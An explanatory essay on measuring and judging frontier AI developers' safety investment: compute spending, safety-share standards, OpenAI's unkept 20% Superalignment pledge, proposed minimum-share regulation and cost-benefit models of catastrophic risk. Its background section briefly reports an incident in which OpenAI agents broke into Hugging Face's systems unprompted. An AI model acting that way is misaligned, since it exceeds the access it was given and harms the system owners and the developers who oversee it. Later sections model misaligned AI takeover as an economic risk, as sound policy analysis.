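# How to judge whether frontier AI developers invest enough in safety

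## What is compared when safety spending is judged

A frontier developer is one of the few companies training AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the nonprofit Epoch AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions inside Google and Meta as the five with the most computing power. To prevent harm from their models, these companies test them for dangerous abilities, filter out requests from people who want to misuse them, guard the model files against theft, and study how to make a model do what its makers intend. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to this work. Judging whether a developer invests enough requires a comparison, and people who argue about the answer are often comparing different things.

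### Where the money goes

The largest cost is computing power, or compute, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies. R&D compute is used for research and for training new models, while inference compute runs the finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these numbers somewhat speculative. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* cites leaked accounts that put the company's 2025 infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion, half a billion more than Epoch AI's estimate for R&D and inference compute combined. R&D compute was also a large share of expenses at two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares.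 It made up about 45% of expenses at Minimax and 59% at Z.ai, compared with 42% at Anthropic. The final training runs that produce models for release use a minority of R&D compute, according to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives firmer totals. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

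An outsider can follow Anthropic's total spending quite closely but cannot tell what part of it goes to safety. The filing's three main cost lines are serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research is presumably part of R&D, while a misuse filter that screens customers' requests probably adds to the cost of serving them. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

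### Why outsiders began asking in 2026

In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development (Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days several company leaders were urging a slower pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted risk prevention to have time to keep up (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its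 research and development*). The companies were left largely to police themselves, and outsiders wanted figures to check them. Anthropic responded that month with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track, among other things, how a developer allocates its compute.

### What a judgement needs

A judge needs a measure of safety investment, a measure of capability gain and a standard that relates them.

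Safety investment can be measured in dollars, people or compute, and the choice affects the result. A team of highly paid researchers who run few experiments makes up a much larger share of payroll than of compute. Developers usually keep these numbers private, although Anthropic has disclosed that safety used about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week of July 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Outsiders without access to such numbers have relied on publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify each developer's research outputs by title and estimates what share concerns safety. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but its results reflect publishing habits as well as effort, because one company's list may be an index of papers and another's a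 front page. It also gives a paper that took a week the same weight as one that took a year.

Safety investment is usually expressed as a safety share, which is safety investment divided by a stated total. The total needs as much care as the numerator. For example, six units of safety compute are 6% of 100 units of R&D compute, but 4% of 150 units if the total also includes 50 units of compute used to serve customers.

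Capability gain is harder to measure. Compute is the most convenient proxy, because more of it has generally produced better models, but capability can also grow faster for other reasons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR guessed that AI's help with the research explained much of the change. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. If METR is right, anyone tracking only the growth of training compute would have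 missed the acceleration.

The alternative is to score the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single number. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version of the index, the order reversed, with Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even the ranking therefore depends on which abilities the judge cares about. An index of this kind also has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. This means the scores can't be used to calculate how many times capability has multiplied and compare that with the growth of a safety budget.

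A standard sets in advance how effort must relate to capability or to danger. Without one, almost any number can pass for adequate. If a developer doubles its safety team from 20 people to 40 while the rest of the company grows from 1,000 to 4,000, managers can correctly say that the team has doubled, while critics can correctly say that its share of staff has fallen. A risk-adjusted standard makes the required effort rise with the risk. A rule that always requires 6% doesn't do this, whereas a risk-adjusted rule might require 6% for today's models and 20% once a model could run a serious cyberattack unaided.

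### Judging the effort or the result

A standard can also apply either to what a developer spends (an input standard) or to the risk that remains, whatever the developer spent (an outcome standard). As a rough parallel, a city could require builders to spend 5% of their budget on fire protection, or require that everyone be able to leave the building within a few minutes.

An auditor with access to the accounts can check whether a developer meets an input standard. But the money can go to work that protects nobody, and a developer under pressure to reach a percentage has a reason to relabel other projects as safety work. Many projects could be relabeled this way, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Outcome standards avoid this problem because only results count, but they require estimates of the probability and size of harms that have mostly not happened yet.

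The result also depends on whether a judge measures risk before or after safeguards. Inherent risk is the expected harm if the developer released the model with no filters, no monitoring and no protection against theft. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once those safeguards are in place. For example, a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen has high inherent risk. Its residual risk may be low if a filter catches nearly all such requests and nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter.

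A risk-adjusted standard has to use both inherent and residual risk. Inherent risk is the better guide to how much protection a model needs, and residual risk is the better guide to whether that protection is working. If a regulator scaled the required safety effort to residual risk, a developer with excellent safeguards would have to do little, and might then cut the safeguards that kept its risk low.

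### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 6 for safety and 94 for capability. A year later it has 400 units and still uses 6% for safety, so safety gets 24 units and capability 376. Over that year, the length of task its models can complete reliably grows eightfold, and the models' inherent risk rises from 100 units of expected harm to 400. In the first year, its safeguards prevented 90% of the 100 units. Has safety kept pace?

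| Reading of "keeping pace" | First year | Second year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share: safety's part of R&D compute does not fall | 6% | 6% | Kept pace |
| Equal growth: safety compute grows as fast as capability | Starting point | Safety 4×, capability 8× | Fell behind |
| Shrinking gap: capability compute minus safety compute gets smaller | 88 units | 352 units | Fell behind |
| Constant residual risk: expected harm after safeguards does not rise | 10 units | 20 if safeguards prevent 95%, 8 if they prevent 98% | Depends on the safeguards |

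Constant share and equal growth are the same test when only compute is compared. Safety compute went from 6 to 24 and capability compute from 94 to 376, so both grew fourfold and safety's share stayed at 6%. The tests give different results only when safety compute is compared with what the models can do. The result then depends on how capability is measured. If the length of tasks the models can complete had only tripled, the same developer with the same budget would have passed. METR's finding matters here because, if a company's models improve faster without faster growth in training compute, its safety compute can fall behind their capabilities even while its safety share stays constant.

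Requiring the gap to shrink is a much stricter test than it sounds. Just to hold the gap at 88 units, the developer would have needed 156 units of safety compute in the second year, which is 39% of its R&D compute and 26 times what it had used the year before. If its R&D compute quadrupled again to 1,600 units, it would need 756 units, or 47%. As a developer keeps growing, the required share approaches half of its R&D compute. But a developer that cut its R&D compute from 100 units to 50 and left safety at 6 would narrow the gap from 88 to 38 without doing any more safety work. The measure therefore favours slowing down at least as much as it favours safety research, which some people would consider an advantage.

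Compute data cannot show whether residual risk stayed constant. If inherent risk quadruples, safeguards that prevented 90% of expected harm must prevent 97.5% to keep the remaining harm at 10 units. If extra safety compute raises the figure only to 95%, the developer can truthfully report that it has halved the proportion of harm that gets through, but residual risk has still doubled. Conversely, a cheap, effective filter might reduce residual risk in a year when the safety share of compute falls, and a developer judged by its inputs would then look negligent.

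### Is a fourfold year realistic?

Compute at the leading developers has been growing at about this rate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI (November 2026), puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, that is a rise of about ninetyfold in roughly three years, or a little over fourfold a year. Totals that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's filing show similar growth, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, a 3.8-fold increase. Tom's Hardware estimates that the part spent on training, research and internal use, which is closest to the R&D compute of the example, grew almost fivefold. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending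 58% of its revenue on compute, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

Spending and computing power can grow at different rates. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for AI hardware) at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, while the electrical capacity of its data centres only tripled, because newer chips do more with the same power. Computing can also become more expensive. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra money bought no extra computing. A developer that reports its safety budget in dollars could show an increase in such a year while its safety researchers ran no more experiments than before.

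Growth at this rate probably cannot last many years. In an illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which would bring their share to about 80% within five years. While the growth lasts, a rule written for this year's budget will apply to one about four times as large next year, and those who have proposed rules disagree about how a developer's safety effort should change in response. Supporters of a fixed minimum share want every developer to reserve at least a stated percentage of its resources for safety, so that the effort grows with the company. Those who weigh cost against expected harm want a developer to keep spending until another dollar of safety work prevents less than a dollar of harm. Those who would tie capability to proven safeguards set no budget, and would hold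 back more capable models until the developer has shown that its protections are good enough for them. Advocates of a duty of proportionate effort would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, given the size of the danger and its own means.

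## The case for a fixed minimum share

The simplest standard for how much safety work is enough is a fixed percentage that applies to every developer, regardless of how dangerous its models seem.

### One third of the research budget

In October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The 25 researchers behind the paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, as Insurance Journal reported at the time. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

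Much of the work that counts towards the third is what most people would call safety research, such as supervising models that can exploit gaps in human oversight, understanding how models work internally, and testing them for dangerous abilities. But the list also includes reducing bias, reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and building defences against other people's AI-enabled attacks. A developer could therefore reach one third with a lot of work that does little to make its own most capable model less dangerous.

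Bengio and colleagues give reasons for spending much more on safety, but they do not derive the figure of one third. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They argue that bigger models will not solve safety problems on their own, that more research may bring progress because there has been so little, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons to go well above 1–3%, but they support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. They come closest to explaining the figure when they remark that one third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a budget covered only safety and capabilities, a third for safety would leave twice as much for capabilities, so the remark makes more sense if part of the budget goes to other work.

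The 6% that Anthropic disclosed for one week of July 2026 is less than a fifth of the proposed minimum. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of compute and the other a share of money, and the proposal covers more kinds of work.

### OpenAI's pledge of one fifth

OpenAI had made a narrower promise three months earlier. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It called the new team its main basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer.

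Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. It had never received anything close to 20% of that compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article that drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was revised every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources stayed anonymous, saying they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

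Five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in summer 2024 that the company would keep the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, likewise wrote of "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*.

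Kwon had a point about the team, because OpenAI did say in its original announcement that it expected others to contribute. But OpenAI had limited that commitment to controlling superhuman AI, while Kwon and Altman spoke of safety in general. That could include the work on current products, which OpenAI had described as separate. Neither said how much compute the company had used.

The base changed too. The senators and Altman both left out the words "secured to date", and the South China Morning Post had written in 2023 of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The omission matters because OpenAI's compute grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that it had roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1–2%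 for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table below assumes that the pledge covered roughly the 2023 amount and shows what each reading would have required at the end of 2025, with the popular reading in the last row.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for the work at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 total in every year | 20,000 | 1.2% |
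| 5% of the 2023 total in every year | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 1–2% of the 2023 total until the fourth year | 1,000–2,000 | About 0.1% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 340,000 | 20% |

The highest figure is at least 170 times the lowest. On the third reading, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027, when the four years end. Even the people whose work depended on the promise could not tell how much compute OpenAI owed them. To be enforceable, the promise needed a stated quantity of compute, an amount due each year, a list of the work that counts and someone outside the company to check.

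### Minimum shares as regulation

By 2026 the idea had been proposed as law. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits. Both percentages are examples rather than firm recommendations.

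Together the two minimums leave only 5% for making models more capable, and their main purpose is to slow that work down. A 25% safety minimum alone would be far weaker, since a developer could put the other 75% into capability. The customer minimum is there partly so that companies can keep earning money while they slow down. A developer could evade it by serving an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data and then sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

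The group is confident that strong limits make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Before then, the group would try out a safety minimum of about 5–20%, starting near 5% and raising it once the rule was producing useful safety research. At 5%, little would go wrong even if developers in effect spent the whole share on capability.

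*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) takes the opposite approach, measuring capability research directly and limiting it. Its illustration uses invented numbers, although the starting share for capability research, 66% of a developer's compute, is close to Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic. That share combines 64% for capability research with 2% for customer use that the developer later trains on. Another 19% of compute serves customers, 4% runs filters against misuse, 4% goes to research that barely affects capability, and 7% sits idle. Under the limit, capability research falls to 20%, 51% goes to customers, and 29% remains for filters, other research and idle chips. Such a limit slows capability research but doesn't guarantee any particular amount of safety research, so the AI Futures Project's separate safety minimum still matters.

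### Why supporters prefer a simple rule

The main attraction of a minimum share is that nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to apply it. Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for frontier models an open challenge. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026), thinks that with the current science, a government cannot decide whether to block a model without making disputed judgement calls. He sees more promise in limits on research compute than Amodei, who favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

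A percentage is also comparatively easy to check. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer log its chip use so that an outside auditor can compare the log with the published shares. Companies can pressure a risk assessor to judge their models safe, and a hostile government can pressure the same assessor to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project argues that a compute rule is less vulnerable to both kinds of pressure, because it applies to every company equally and makes it clearer whether a company has cheated.

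A developer that alone moves a quarter of its compute to safety may fall behind its rivals. If every developer has to do the same, none of them falls behind the others for that reason. This only works among developers the law covers. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about 4–8 months and guesses that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. The same percentage can also burden some developers more than others. Serving customers took about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a 70% minimum would force it to reorganise most of its computing, while a company that already spent 65% on customers would have to change little.

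A reserved share also protects work that pays off slowly. The Superalignment team had to compete for chips every quarter against products that customers were waiting for. Risk limits may not solve this, because a developer can often lower this month's risk with better monitoring and put off research that it will need in three years. The AI Futures Project lists this as a weakness of risk-based rules, though it considers a well-run version of them the ideal.

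### The number does not come from risk

A one-third rule requires the same share from a developer whose model can barely write a working program as from one whose model can hack a bank. Because the rule does not adjust for risk, a developer could comply every year while residual risk kept rising.

Most supporters accept this and treat the share as a floor. Bengio and colleagues would also make developers prove that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, and they want requirements that tighten automatically when models reach certain capabilities. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. It eventually wants to cap the risk each company may cause per month, but thinks such a system needs more preparation. A rough rule now may well be better than a precise one that arrives too late, but this argument supports having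 some minimum and does little to show that it should be 25% or 33%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine what is lost by fixing a percentage before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying new capabilities too long. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing early made outcomes only slightly worse, unless safety research also made models more capable. That is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. The model's inputs are also judgements rather than measurements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes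 from an example by the AI Futures Project.

Gan also finds that when compute for safety work is taken from customers, safety should get more compute relative to customers early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. A flat percentage does not reflect this. If the most dangerous period is near, the finding also suggests that a trial at 5% should be short.

### A share of a growing total

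In Gan's scenario, total compute doubles every six months. If safety gets a constant 5% of it, the compute for safety doubles at the same rate, but so does the compute for capability research.

If the developer in Dean and Larsen's illustration has 100 units of compute, capability research gets 66 units before the limit and 20 after it. If total compute then quadruples in a year, roughly the recent rate at OpenAI, the 20% share grows to 80 units, more than capability research got before the limit. Growth at that rate would undo the cut in about ten months. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter minimums, capability research gets 5% directly, and the group assumes that safety research accidentally contributes as much again. Starting from the same 66 units, growth would undo that cut in about 16 months.

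The limit would still slow capability research, which would have 80 units of compute after a year instead of 264. But the slowdown would be proportionally smaller than the cut in compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so cutting capability research's share from 66% to 20% would leave it running at about 55% of its unrestricted speed.

The AI Futures Project has a related doubt about its own proposal, which is that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are more useful for safety research. Its main remedy is to change the percentages as measured capability rises. It also lists absolute limits as an option. A fixed cap on capability compute would stay the same as a company bought more chips, though better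 algorithms would still let the company do more with the compute it was allowed.

It is much less clear how safety research itself depends on scale. If a problem needs a certain amount of experimentation, 5% of a large developer's compute may be enough, while 30% of a small developer's may be too little. Gan's model can't resolve this because it assumes safety knowledge depends on the share of compute, not the amount.

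### Would developers just relabel their work?

A company can easily relabel product research as safety research when the work serves both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the product easier to sell. A regulator who has to sort such cases knows much less about them than the company does.

The AI Futures Project's answer is to require developers to publish all results from the safety compute, and all code apart from approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that hid capability research in this part of its budget would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, rather than judge what it was for.

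This is clever and probably deals with the worst abuses, but researchers may avoid using the company's newest code and methods in experiments that rivals will read, which makes the results less relevant to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project recognises this problem and would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Some safety work is also dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how people get past a filter against biological weapons. And publication does little about padding, because a company can fill its quota with easy experiments that no competitor would want to copy and still pass the audit.

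Dean and Larsen's classification rule also makes relabelling harder. It counts any research that improves capability as capability research, even if the research improves safety too, so a developer gains nothing by stressing the safety benefits of a mixed project. But the rule may discourage research that makes models both safer and more capable, which may include some of the most useful safety work.

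### What other industries do

In the industries that AI researchers cite as models, regulators mostly judge results. The AI Futures Project mentions the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. Bengio and colleagues point to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies make a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe enough. An aircraft maker that exceeded the FAA's limit could not make up for it by showing that it had spent a third of its budget on safety.

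Minimum spending shares exist outside safety regulation. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires US health insurers to spend at least 80% of their premium income, or 85% for large employers' plans, on medical care and on improving its quality. Insurers that spend less must pay their customers a rebate. The law shows that a government can enforce a minimum share across an entire industry. But the definitions matter a great deal, because insurers gain by counting administrative costs as quality improvement, and regulators have had to write detailed rules about what qualifies. Research is harder to classify than the bills and payrolls those rules cover.

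Information security offers a looser comparison. Companies often compare their security budget with their total spending on information technology, and a company whose share is far below its peers' should be able to explain why. But comparing companies this way is weak evidence of whether any of them spends enough. The ratio can rise after a break-in or fall because the company bought more software, and the security budget may leave out engineers who build security into products. Most importantly, a company sets its security budget mainly to limit its own losses. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people outside the company, so a ratio that is adequate for a retailer could be far too low for an AI developer.

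## The case for weighing cost against expected harm

Economists would say that a developer should keep spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. That harm includes everyone's losses, not only the company's. American judges have used a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent.

### What the last dollar buys

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose also that every $50 million spent on safety work halves the remaining expected harm.

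| Safety spending | Expected harm left | Harm prevented by the latest $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 million | – |
| $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $100 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| $150 million | $125 million | $125 million |
| $200 million | $62.5 million | $62.5 million |
| $250 million | $31.3 million | $31.3 million |

The developer should spend $200 million, because the next $50 million would prevent only about $31 million of harm.

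Let x be safety spending, p(x) the probability of a catastrophe after that spending, and H the size of the harm. Society bears both the spending and the remaining expected harm, so the best level of spending for society minimizes x + p(x)H. An extra dollar of spending reduces the expected harm by −p′(x)H, where p′(x) is the change in probability per dollar. If each dollar achieves less than the one before, the total is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar, which is when −p′(x)H = 1.

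The average return on safety work is a poor guide to whether a developer spends enough. At $100 million, the developer in the table prevents $7.50 of harm per dollar on average, but it is spending only half of what it should. At $250 million, it still prevents almost $4 of harm per dollar on average, although the last $50 million cost more than the harm it prevented.

Under this risk-adjusted standard, the required budget need not grow in proportion to the danger. If the possible damage were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the required budget would rise by only 75%, to $350 million, because halving the harm would still cost only $50 million. If safety work became less productive as models improved, the budget would have to rise faster, up to the point where further work was no longer worth its cost.

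### An estimate for the United States

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value that US government agencies put on a statistical life, about $10 million. This is a price for small reductions in risk. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's average GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate.

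But removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000, and perhaps no amount of money can do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical American divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. With no spending, there is a 1% chance that a one-off catastrophe kills everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the chance down from 1% to 0.75%.

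The best level of spending then satisfies a simple condition:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption, or about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000. With deliberately low values for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%), multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

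Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, because he assumes that spending works better than this. This spending would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives estimates from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP.

| Change to the main assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% without any spending | 8.3% |
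| Risk is 2% without any spending | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

In these results, the amount worth spending on safety work rises and then falls as the work becomes more effective. It isn't worth buying much when the work achieves little, and the country needs less of it when it achieves a great deal. An outsider who learned only that safety research had become more productive could not tell whether a developer should spend more or less.

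Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Under the main assumptions, the first dollar prevents roughly three dollars of expected loss, but if spending were five times less effective, it would prevent only about 60 cents.

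The simulations place no value on future generations and assume a risk between 0% and 2%. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he widens the range to 0–10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP. He also compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost almost 4% of GDP while limiting deaths from a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The comparison makes large numbers seem less strange, but it is weak evidence that they are right because, as he admits, few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

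### When no budget is enough

Jones assumes that someone will build the dangerous AI. But if safety work barely reduces a large risk, it may be more sensible not to build the AI, and a rule about the last dollar of safety spending can't show this. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider that choice by imagining a benevolent planner who can let AI take over running the economy. In their model, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI's goals match people's, and everyone dies if they don't.

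In the paper's preferred case, the planner accepts the gamble only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. This threshold depends heavily on risk aversion, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

When risk aversion is above 1, the satisfaction anyone can get from consumption has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth cannot make up for a substantial chance of losing everything. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, so very rapid growth can justify a very high chance of that loss. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1. But those estimates come from choices about ordinary consumption, and the two acknowledge that applying them to human extinction is untested. Because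 the tolerated risk changes about 40,000-fold between two plausible inputs, it can't serve as a precise limit for regulators.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI completely safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes over, and a further 1% chance that its goals go wrong and cause extinction after 50 years. With risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the figure is 87.5% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

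These percentages are how much it would be worth paying for complete safety. The calculation doesn't estimate how much risk safety research removes, so 10% is closer to a maximum price than to a recommended budget. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They may be right, but that also depends on whether spending can achieve much of the safety they describe.

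Their 10% figure also reflects less caution than it seems to. They connect it with the view of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI below 0.01%. But their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, which has only a 0.5% chance of happening in their own illustration of LeCun's view. The planner is therefore paying to remove a risk of about 2%, 200 times the overall risk in that illustration.

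*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also objects that this kind of work assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. The objection matters most for Growiec and Prettner, who assume that misaligned AI would certainly cause extinction. Jones uses the chance of extinction as an input, so a reader who accepts the objection can use a lower value.

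### How the required effort rises with capability

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) derives a formula for how much more protection a better model needs, which national estimates don't show. The formula applies to firms that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and not to the laboratories that build it. But it is a clear example of how the required amount of protection can rise with capability.

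A firm in the model chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it against attackers. Deployment gives attackers more ways in, and defence closes them. The chance of a breach is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and defence, so it is 50% when deployment and defence are equal. The damage from a breach grows with the amount deployed, the size of loss that the firm's systems would allow, and the AI's capability.

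For one unit of deployment, let k be loss size times capability, and d the defence. The expected loss is k/(1 + d) and the defence costs d. A little more defence reduces the expected loss by k/(1 + d)² for each unit spent. The firm should stop when this equals 1, which gives

d = √k − 1

If k is 1 or less, even the first unit of defence isn't worth its cost. Raising k from 4 to 16 raises the best defence per unit of deployment from 1 to 3.

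| Loss size × capability | Best defence per unit | Chance of a breach | Expected loss left per unit | Defence that would keep the loss at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 25% | 4 | 7 |
| 64 | 7 | 12.5% | 8 | 31 |

Residual risk doubles at each step even though the firm spends what the rule requires. Holding the expected loss at 2 when k reaches 16 would take 7 units of defence, and the last few would cost more than they saved. An economist would therefore judge the firm's spending adequate, but someone who believes that safety keeps pace only if residual risk doesn't rise would not. In the earlier example, where each $50 million halved the harm, residual harm stayed roughly constant as the danger grew. Whether the two standards agree therefore depends on how quickly the returns to safety work diminish.

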